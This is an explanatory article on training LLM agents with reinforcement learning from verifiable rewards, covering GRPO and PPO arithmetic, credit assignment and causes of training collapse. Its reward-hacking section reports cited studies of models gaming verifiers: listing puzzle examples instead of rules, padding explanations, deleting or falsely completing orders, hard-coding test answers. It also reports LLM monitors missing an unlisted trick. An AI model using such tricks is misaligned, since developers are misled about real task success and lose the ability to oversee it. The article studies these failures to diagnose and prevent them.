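# How LLM Agents Fail Under Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards: Names, Mechanisms and Measurement

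## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and what changes when the model is an agent?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes attempts that passed more probable and attempts that failed less probable. Developers use the method for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code with unit tests. Since 2024 they have extended it from single answers to agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps and call tools such as a search engine or a command line.

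The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second neural network called the reward model learns from human preferences to score responses. RLVR keeps that method's objective but replaces the reward model with a fixed rule that returns yes or no.

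That rule, the verifier, can be wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some incorrect ones. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reduces such errors by using mathematics problems rewritten so that every answer is an integer, which a parser seldom misreads. A model can also learn to earn the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Many other failures can occur even with a perfect verifier, and most of them start in the arithmetic of the training loop.

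### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and reinforcement learning treats choosing a token as an action.

The most common form of the loop goes back to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In each round, the training program draws a batch of prompts and keeps a frozen copy of the current policy. It uses that copy to sample several complete attempts at each prompt, then scores every attempt. It converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than a baseline. Then it adjusts the model's weights so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become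 less probable. The next round starts from the updated model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question and made one update per round, while *DAPO* sampled 16 attempts at each of 512 prompts and made 16 updates per round.

GRPO and RLVR can each be used without the other. DeepSeek's original GRPO experiments scored attempts with a learned reward model, and *Tulu 3* paired its verifier with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and video games, as described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

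PPO and GRPO differ mainly in the baseline. A reward of 1 means little on a prompt that the model nearly always solves and a great deal on one that it nearly always fails, so the raw reward is a poor guide to what the model should change. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward from each point in the text. For language models this network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and it has to learn a prediction for every token from a score that usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO drops the network and compares each attempt with the others at the same prompt. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

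$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token in the attempt receives this same number.

If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25. The variance is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433$, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25 / 0.433$, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. *DAPO* uses rewards of +1 and −1, which give the same advantages because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The advantages do depend slightly on how the standard deviation is calculated. The, figures above divide by the group size, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); dividing by seven instead gives +1.62 and −0.54.

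If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all attempts have the same outcome. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this bias among the method's trade-offs, and some versions of GRPO leave the division out.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, and the standard deviation is also 0. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. All eight advantages are then exactly zero, so the update treats an attempt that was one sign error away from the answer the same as gibberish. The advantages are also zero if all eight attempts succeed. The model therefore learns from a prompt only when its reward variance, the spread of rewards within the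 group, is above zero.

In *DAPO*'s runs, the share of prompts that the model always solved kept growing, so each batch had fewer useful prompts. *DAPO* therefore discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. Adding this step after several other changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. *DAPO* tested the changes in only one order, so the eight-point gain may not carry over to a setup without the others.

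### Limits on the update

The advantage sets the direction of an update, and other parts of the training loop limit its size. Developers watch three quantities to see how the policy is changing.

PPO compares the new policy with the frozen copy that produced the attempts. For a token $o_t$ that follows the text $s_t$, the probability ratio is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid s_t)}$$

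and training maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token from a successful attempt that had probability 0.10 earns credit for rising to 0.12 and none for rising further. Clipping removes the incentive to go past the limit; it does not forbid it, and updates aimed at other tokens can still carry the probability beyond. Schulman and colleagues tried the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Without any limit the average was −0.39, dragged down by one task on which training ended far below random. With clipping at 0.2 it was 0.82. GRPO took the clipped objective over.

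Clipping limits probability increases more tightly for rare tokens. In *DAPO*'s example, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops receiving credit. For a token at 0.9, the same rule gives a ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. The system therefore raises the upper clipping parameter to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.

The second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

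$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is an average over outputs $o$ sampled from the current policy for a prompt $q$. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable those outputs are under the current policy than under the reference, and it is zero if the two policies are the same. DeepSeek subtracted 0.04 times this quantity from the objective, a penalty that pulls the model back toward the reference even on prompts where all advantages are zero. *DAPO* omits the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that training has damaged the model.

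The third is policy entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it in two stages, first for one position and then as an average over all positions of a response $y$ and over many prompts $x$:

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t), \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t\right]$$

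A model that gives two tokens equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 at that position. If the split is 99 to 1, the entropy is 0.056. Reinforcement learning tends to lower average entropy because it moves probability toward outputs that have already earned rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. Falling entropy also reduces reward variance, because identical attempts earn identical rewards. In the first *DAPO* runs, entropy fell quickly and the attempts within some groups became nearly identical.

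### What an agent adds

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes generating a single answer as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Each token the model chooses is simply added to the current state to form the next one, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices.

An agent works in turns. The blogger cameronrwolfe describes a typical setup in detail in *Agentic RL*. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call between special markers. The closing marker halts generation. The harness, the software around the model, parses the call, runs it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches the turn limit. The complete record of observations, reasoning, actions and final reward is called a trajectory. Each trajectory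 needs its own isolated copy of the environment, because an agent that edits a file or a database entry would otherwise disturb the other attempts in its group.

The model therefore does not write all of the text in a trajectory. Developers commonly mask tool outputs from the training objective so that the model does not learn to predict search results or error messages. These outputs still affect the tokens the model generates after them.

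The environment also has its own state, and the model never receives most of it. An agent that queries a database receives only the rows that the query returns. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore models agent training as a partially observable process, in which the agent acts on an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$ rather than the full state $s_t$. The same action after the same text can have different results, because a web page may change or a request may time out.

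Agent trajectories are also long. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a grade-school mathematics problem takes one turn and 200 to 800 tokens, while a task from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, takes 20 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens. Some developers add rewards for intermediate steps, but often the agent gets only one reward, at the end.

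### Why credit is hard to assign

Suppose a coding agent takes 64 turns, close to the average in one SWE-bench setup that Zhang cites, and fails because it edited the wrong file at turn 3. If two of the eight attempts in its group succeeded, every token it wrote gets an advantage of −0.58, including those in the sixty sensible turns that followed. Every token in a successful attempt gets +1.73, even if the attempt was full of pointless searches. These errors partly cancel over many groups because useful actions appear more often in successes than in failures, so giving every token in an attempt the same advantage works reasonably well for short trajectories. The signal on any single decision is much weaker in long trajectories, by an amount that depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together. Zhang warns against using a universal multiplier for length.

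More samples do not solve every part of the problem. A call that looks bad in hindsight may have been the best choice given what the agent knew, or a sensible attempt to find out more. Most current methods judge calls by the outcome and do not distinguish these cases from mistakes. Zhang also gives a small proof that the text of a trajectory can fail to determine even whether the credit should be positive or negative. Suppose an agent always succeeds, using tool A on half of its tasks and tool B on the other half, and its choice happens to track some hidden feature of the environment. Tool A might have worked on every task and tool B only where the agent used it, or the reverse. The logs are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine which tool deserves the credit.

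The direct way to find out how a choice affected the reward is to restore the environment to the moment before the choice, try the alternative, and compare the rewards. This is fairly easy with plain text, because one can sample new continuations from any point in an answer. With an agent, one has to save and restore the files, the web session and anything else the tools changed, and a live website can't be restored this way.

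Researchers have proposed many substitutes that need less computation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole trajectory with credit for single steps, and sets the mix by how improbable each response was under the model. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model picks out critical turns when it summarizes its progress. Training then compares successful and failed attempts and strengthens the advantages on those turns. The developers of GLM-5.2, a recent open model, went back from GRPO to PPO and its value function, partly because their long trajectories split into different numbers of pieces and no longer formed comparable groups. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit between January 2024 and July 2026, which suggests the problem is still open.

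### Failures of training and failures of an agent

A finished agent can fail a task because it misread a page or because the site was down. Even a good policy will have some failures like these, so one such trajectory is not evidence about training. A failure of the training process appears across updates. On the same tasks, the policy is worse in some respect after 250 updates than it was after 100. It may earn less reward, or it may get worse in a way the reward doesn't measure, such as trying a narrower range of approaches. The search agent with the falling entropy is an example.

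Research on failure under RLVR is mainly about the training process. It covers an individual agent's errors when training caused or hid them. For example, if a search tool returns nothing and the agent guesses the right answer, the verifier gives a reward of 1, the training log records a success, and the update makes the agent more likely to guess after an empty search.

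## How does reward hacking differ from the other ways training goes wrong?

A coding agent hacks its reward if it recognizes the tests and prints the expected outputs instead of computing them. In RLVR, reward hacking usually exploits a flaw in the verifier. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) says such flaws let a model collect higher rewards without getting better at the intended task.

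Two other patterns are easy to confuse with reward hacking. In a collapse, the reward falls sharply and stays low. In unrewarded degradation, reward and task success both rise while something nobody scored gets worse.

Suppose a coding agent attempts the same 100 tasks after 100 training updates and again after 250. The first time, 60 solutions pass the training tests and 55 are correct. If 90 pass the second time but only 50 are correct, the agent has hacked its reward. If only 5 pass, training has collapsed. If 80 pass and 75 are correct, but the agent now finds only one way to solve each task instead of four, training has made its solutions less varied.

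The training log usually records only the number of attempts that pass the verifier. The collapse is visible in that number, but whether a rise from 60 to 80 or from 60 to 90 comes from hacking or progress is not. Telling them apart requires a better measurement of the goal than the verifier provides, and a developer who had one that was easy to run would already be training on it.

### A case where the goal is measurable

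Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a model's explanations can be scored exactly. The model has to name the features that determined the decision of an authorization policy, a small program that allows or blocks an action based on features such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered and give each explanation a true score.

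The 4-billion-parameter model began with a true score of 0.731. After 150 training steps on the true score, it averaged 0.871 over two runs. The researchers then trained it on a flawed verifier that checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. The reward reached 0.940, but the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. In all ten replication runs, training on this verifier gave a lower true score than training on the exact verifier, though the difference varied in size and was statistically clear in only seven.

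Another verifier checked only whether the model stated the right decision. The reward reached its maximum almost at once, and 137 of the 150 steps then carried no learning signal because every attempt in a group earned the same reward. The true score ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting value. The model had stopped learning without finding a trick, although the high reward and flat true score look like hacking on a chart.

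### Answers that list the examples

Most studies have no exact score, so researchers need another way to catch a hack. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found one for inductive logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model must write the simplest logical rule that explains the directions, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car.

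The verifier runs the rule on the same trains and checks that it gets every direction right. But a model can also pass by listing the answers (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on). Some outputs made the list look like a rule by stating that a train goes east if it has one of several cars identified by name.

To detect these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, leave their colours and other attributes alone, and run the same output again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. An output that passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are private.

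They gave each model 1,000 puzzles, of which 250 were in the hardest tier:

| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Hardest 250 solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
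| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Ministral-3 | 0 | 0 | 1–7% |

GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% of the hardest puzzles, but the original verifier would count about 77% of them as solved.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Their comparison between models is weak evidence, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts despite going through RLVR. The difference between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 is stronger evidence, because the later version had the same kind of training for longer.

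Their best evidence is a controlled experiment that trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one on the original verifier and one on a verifier that used renamed puzzles. In the first run, the original verifier's reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score levelled off, and the gap grew to about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run there was almost no gap. This shows that training with a weak verifier can produce the shortcut, at least for one model on one kind of puzzle.

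### Hacks and honest failures

The renaming test works because a list of names has no honest use in these puzzles. In agent tasks, a score can also be too high because the agent made ordinary mistakes that the verifier missed. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studies whether a monitor, a second model that reads the agent's log, can distinguish reward hacking from these mistakes.

The agent in this study matches customer orders to delivery records and marks each order complete. It sees a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking an order complete without citing valid delivery records for it.

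In one scripted comparison, three agents each get six orders, and all score 100% despite getting only three orders right. The first worked on every order but entered wrong quantities for two and left out evidence for another. The second handled three orders and marked all six complete, and the third handled three and deleted the rest. To tell them apart, Kezendirane replays each log, undoes the suspicious action in the final state and recalculates the score. The score drops to 50% for the two cheating agents but doesn't change for the honest one, which has no suspicious action to undo.

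Kezendirane used labels made this way to test monitors on 60 unscripted attempts by a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B. The agent used one of the two tricks in 14 of the attempts, and another 35 were honest failures.

| Monitor | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt listing the two tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt defining manipulation by its effect | 4 | 0 |
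| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt defining manipulation by its effect | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, one for each trick | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt made the small monitor either flag honest agents or miss most of the exploits. Gemini did better, rating a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest failure with an inflated score about 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the small monitor with the same prompt. With only 14 exploits, the 95% interval for Gemini runs from 66% to 93%, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

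The fixed rules did best because Kezendirane wrote them for known tricks. A further test used a trick that no rule or prompt mentioned, in which the agent adds easy extra orders to its list and completes them to raise the percentage. The rules caught none of the 25 scripted examples. Gemini also caught none, although its explanations usually described the extra orders correctly. The small monitor, using the prompt that lists the two known tricks, caught all 25, but its explanations all said, incorrectly, that the agent had removed required orders.

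The labels are similarly limited, because researchers can undo only the tricks they have thought of, and a replay can't show whether the agent meant to cheat or was confused. A reported rate of reward hacking therefore depends on which tricks the researchers knew to look for and how they counted honest mistakes.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking differently. It gives coding agents visible tests that exercise each feature of a program separately, then runs hidden tests that combine the features, and counts the whole difference between the two pass rates as reward hacking. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Another wrote a database that passed all of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones, because its features failed when combined.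 Zhao and colleagues say the second agent was not hacking deliberately, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare, but their measure counts both programs' gaps as reward hacking.

### Cases that fit two patterns

A weak check can also reward an honest mistake during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 Python problems. One copy was rewarded on the original tests, about three per problem, and the other on about a hundred extra tests per problem. In the first run, 2,821 rewarded solutions failed the extra tests. An audit found that about 48% of these were truly wrong, while the rest failed because of quirks in the tests. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. The rate of false passes did not grow over 400 steps.

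The weak tests inflated the reward by about 8 points, but both copies improved, and on new problems they finished within 0.2 points of each other. Reward and success both rose, so the curves do not show hacking. Yet the verifier rewarded hundreds of buggy responses, and test suites for larger software tasks also accept wrong patches. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) would call each of those buggy responses a hack, because it applies the term to any incorrect response that the verifier accepts.

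Real improvement and growing exploitation can also happen in the same run. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak grading model scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Early in training, about 39% of the criteria it newly credited did not deserve credit, and by the end this share had risen by about 25 percentage points. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

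A result described as a collapse can be reward hacking. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound reasoning, and their accuracy rose but levelled off too low. When it was "python", they wrote fake code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero, which the paper calls a collapse. But any answer with the keyword still earned the reward, so by the distinction above this is reward hacking, and a developer watching only the reward might see nothing wrong.

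The same study has a case of the opposite kind, in which a verifier rejected correct answers whenever a language detector classified them as English. One model switched to Chinese. Another exploited the check by repeating English words in a way that the detector did not classify as English, but it also achieved the goal, because it kept improving at arithmetic.

Researchers also disagree about whether training creates hacks or merely keeps those the model already had. Zhang's evidence favours the second view, while Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) favour the first in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on questions about images and looked only at the answers that earned more reward than the earlier model's answers. In several set-ups, hacks were more common among these than among all answers, which suggests that the extra reward came disproportionately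 from hacking.

A small experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offers a possible reconciliation. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16%, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. Because all the problems update the same weights, accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on every problem, and rejecting it makes it less likely. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis about larger models.

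### The wide and narrow meanings

Some researchers use "reward hacking" for nearly all of these failures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes padded answers, flattery, invented reasoning and the rewriting of tests. Yao and colleagues include needless refusals and stock phrases. The argument for this wide use is that the failures share a cause, because any reward simplifies what people want and training pushes the model toward whatever the simplification left out. Wang and colleagues add that a model that learns one shortcut may later misbehave more broadly.

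In the narrow sense, reward hacking covers only cases where the model exploits the check itself. Kezendirane counts a hack as successful only if a specific manipulation raised the score. The narrow sense is more useful for choosing a remedy, because different failures need different fixes. A better verifier removed the shortcut in Helff and colleagues' experiment, but it would not help with a run that collapsed because the updates were too large.

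A third definition, which Wang and colleagues credit to Skalse and colleagues, requires that performance on the true goal fall. Arunkumar and colleagues' padded explanations meet this definition, but Helff and colleagues' training run doesn't, because the score on renamed puzzles levelled off rather than fell.

Much of the disagreement depends on what one includes in the goal. If a developer wanted only correct code, an agent's loss of variety is unrewarded degradation. If the developer also wanted variety but left it out of the reward, the same run counts as hacking under the wide definition. Bluffing is similarly ambiguous because, in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the agent receives reward for a claim that the verifier cannot check, whether or not the claim is true.

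## Why does multi-turn training become unstable?

A training run can collapse even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train four small Qwen models to answer questions with a search engine. In all four runs the reward rose at first, then fell to zero within 300 steps.

In an unstable run, the updates damage the model. Each update follows the gradient, which specifies how far and in which direction to change every weight. Gradients that point slightly the wrong way make the model worse over many updates, while a sudden jump in their size can let a few updates undo hundreds of earlier ones. Researchers have traced the damage to correct answers that lose probability, to tool outputs that lead the model into improbable text, and to small numerical differences between the software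 that samples attempts and the software that trains on them.

### When correct answers become less probable

GRPO should make successful attempts more probable. Deng and colleagues found that in search agents it often fails to, a problem they call lazy likelihood displacement. To detect it, they take everything the model wrote in a correct attempt, leave out the tool outputs, and compare the log-probabilities before and after training. Displacement has occurred if

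$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big[\ln \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid c_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid c_t)\big] \le \epsilon$$

where $y_t$ is what the model wrote at turn $t$, $c_t$ is the text before it, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, zero or a negative number. In the search agents the sum was often negative, so the correct answers had become less probable.

The instability starts because successful and failed attempts often begin with the same search. Suppose all eight attempts at a question open with the same sensible query and two succeed. Each success raises the query's probability with an advantage of +1.73, and each failure lowers it with an advantage of −0.58. These total about 3.46 in each direction and cancel out, so the query gets no credit.

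Cancellation explains why the probability of a good search stops rising. Deng and colleagues prove that the probability can also fall when two conditions hold. First, the model assigns the failed responses low probability. Training adjusts the score of a sampled token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its probability, so a token at 0.01 gets about ten times the adjustment of a token at 0.9. Second, the model represents the failed and correct responses similarly. It computes each next token from an internal vector, and if two texts have similar vectors, making a token less probable after one also makes it less probable after the other. Training against the failed responses can then lower the probability of the correct ones more than training on the correct ones raises it.

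Both conditions became more common as training went on. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of failed attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a successful attempt. The probability of the first search also fell faster than the probability of the model's next action.

Some of this overlap may come from the data. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that search-agent researchers, including Deng and colleagues, commonly use. Of 9,000 training questions, 3,321 needed a document that the copy lacks. An agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory. On 866 of those 1,697, it was right in some attempts and wrong in others, so the same reasonable search could be rewarded in one attempt and penalized in another.

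In Deng and colleagues' main example, the probability of correct responses stayed flat for about 60 steps, then declined slowly over the next 60, while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the probability dropped steeply, the reward began to fall, and the gradients exploded. The researchers describe this as a death spiral. Displacement makes the model less confident, so its attempts contain more improbable tokens. When an attempt fails, those tokens produce larger updates, which lower the probability of correct responses further.

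They tested part of this explanation at different stages of training. For each question in a small sample, they started from the same model, applied a single GRPO update, and measured how the probability of the correct responses changed. Between steps 120 and 140, the update lowered that probability for more than half of the questions.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training objective for responses with a positive or zero advantage. If one of the model's actions in such a response has become less probable overall, the penalty adds up the drops in probability for the tokens that became less probable. The scores below are the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question sets.

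| Model | GRPO, best checkpoint before collapse | GRPO with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The smaller base model tended to search only once. When the researchers weakened the penalty on its final answers to encourage more searching, its score rose to 0.440, a gain of 41% over plain GRPO. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 45.2%.

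Comparing against the best checkpoint before collapse is fair to GRPO, but the penalized models could also train for longer, so the gains combine the effects of the penalty and the extra training. Varying the strength of the penalty gives better evidence about the cause. Without the penalty, the smaller instruction-tuned model collapsed around step 200. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 steps. However, the penalty limits how far the policy can move, so it might also prevent collapses with other causes.

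Deng and colleagues note that PPO is more stable than GRPO in this setting, which suggests that comparing attempts within a group contributes to the instability. But PPO can also collapse. In *C3* (2026), a PPO agent with rewards for intermediate steps fell from 69.0% to 11.2% success on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its final reasoning became repetitive and ran to the length limit.

Shared text also caused trouble in training *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent. Its developers split each trajectory into several training samples that began with the same long text, and training quickly collapsed. Using only one turn from each trajectory solved the problem. The developers relate the collapse to a loss of reward variance, so the case supports the idea that shared text is risky but doesn't confirm that displacement was the reason.

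### When tool output leads to improbable text

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. Training was stable when the model had only one turn, but when it could read the output of its code and continue, the gradients spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed.

Xue and colleagues attribute the instability to text from the Python interpreter, which can differ greatly from what the model saw in its original training. Masking this text does not stop it from making the model's next tokens more random, and those tokens then become part of the context for the following turn. In one trajectory they examined, the model's tokens were mostly probable in the first turn, included improbable stretches in the second and third, and were nonsense in the fourth.

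Improbable tokens produce large gradients. For a sampled token $c$ with ratio $\rho$ and advantage $\hat{A}$, the gradient with respect to the model's token scores has a size proportional to

$$\rho\,|\hat{A}|\,\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \textstyle\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

unless clipping has switched the update off. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The square root is 0.14 if the model samples the likely token and 1.27 if it samples the unlikely one. It can never exceed 1.41, so this factor keeps gradients large but cannot make them explode.

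The ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when sampled can become very large in failed attempts. Clipping limits the ratio's effect in successful attempts, but in failed ones the minimum in the clipped objective selects the unclipped value when the ratio is high. For example, if a token in a failed attempt had a probability of 0.0001 when the model sampled it, and updates aimed at other tokens raise that probability to 0.01, the ratio is 100. The token then contributes 100 times as much to the next update as it would at a ratio of 1.

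Xue and colleagues noticed that drifting trajectories often contain what they call a void turn, in which the model produces neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. It may write half a program, repeat itself or stop too early. Void turns are rare in successful trajectories, so SimpleTIR excludes every trajectory with a void turn from the update.

With this filter, the model scored 50.5 on AIME 2024. Unfiltered multi-turn training peaked at 20.8, slightly below the 22.1 of a model trained without tools. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, the filter raised the score from 73.1 to 88.4.

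The filter clearly works, but other tests make it somewhat less certain why. If improbable tokens and large ratios cause the collapse, removing them directly should help about as much as the filter does. Masking the least probable tokens gave an AIME score of only 23.3, and masking the highest ratios gave 26.3. Xue and colleagues argue that the thresholds are hard to set and that these methods still let GRPO penalize the sensible turns before a breakdown, which teaches the model to avoid multi-turn work.

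Another test supports that reply. The researchers stopped each attempt at its first void turn but kept the trajectory in the update, and the score was 26.1. Stopping early was not enough while the model still learned from the failed trajectory. The results show that training on these trajectories does harm, but they don't separate the effect of large gradients from the effect of penalizing the wrong turns.

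Whether the filter is suitable also depends on the task. Xue and colleagues' agent does not need to end a turn without code or an answer, but a customer-service agent might need to end one with a question. Training can also break tool use by over-amplifying the control tokens that structure a call.

### When two programs disagree about probabilities

Developers normally use one program, the inference engine, to sample attempts quickly and another, the training engine, to calculate gradients. Both load the same weights but do the arithmetic in different orders. Because computers round as they calculate, the two engines give slightly different probabilities to the same token, which is called training–inference mismatch.

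The difference between the inference engine and the training engine is usually tiny but occasionally matters. In one solution to a math problem, the inference engine's most likely continuation of "The problem states" was "that", while the training engine's was a colon and a line break.

The standard correction is an importance ratio, the training engine's probability for a token divided by the inference engine's. Consider a response with two tokens:

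| | Inference engine | Training engine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.927 | 0.950 | 1.025 |
| Second token | 0.0202 | 0.0300 | 1.485 |

The inference engine samples the second token less often than the training engine would, so the update should weight it by 1.485 when it appears. The ratio for the whole response is the product of the token ratios, about 1.52. In both rows the training engine's odds are 1.5 times the inference engine's, yet the ratio is close to 1 for the confident token and almost 1.5 for the improbable one. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive this relationship in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* and find that the size of the disagreement in odds hardly depends on the model's confidence, so mismatch affects the ratio most for improbable tokens.

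*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities exactly match the training engine's, to test whether mismatch alone can cause a collapse. The first experiment used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping. With an ordinary inference engine, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

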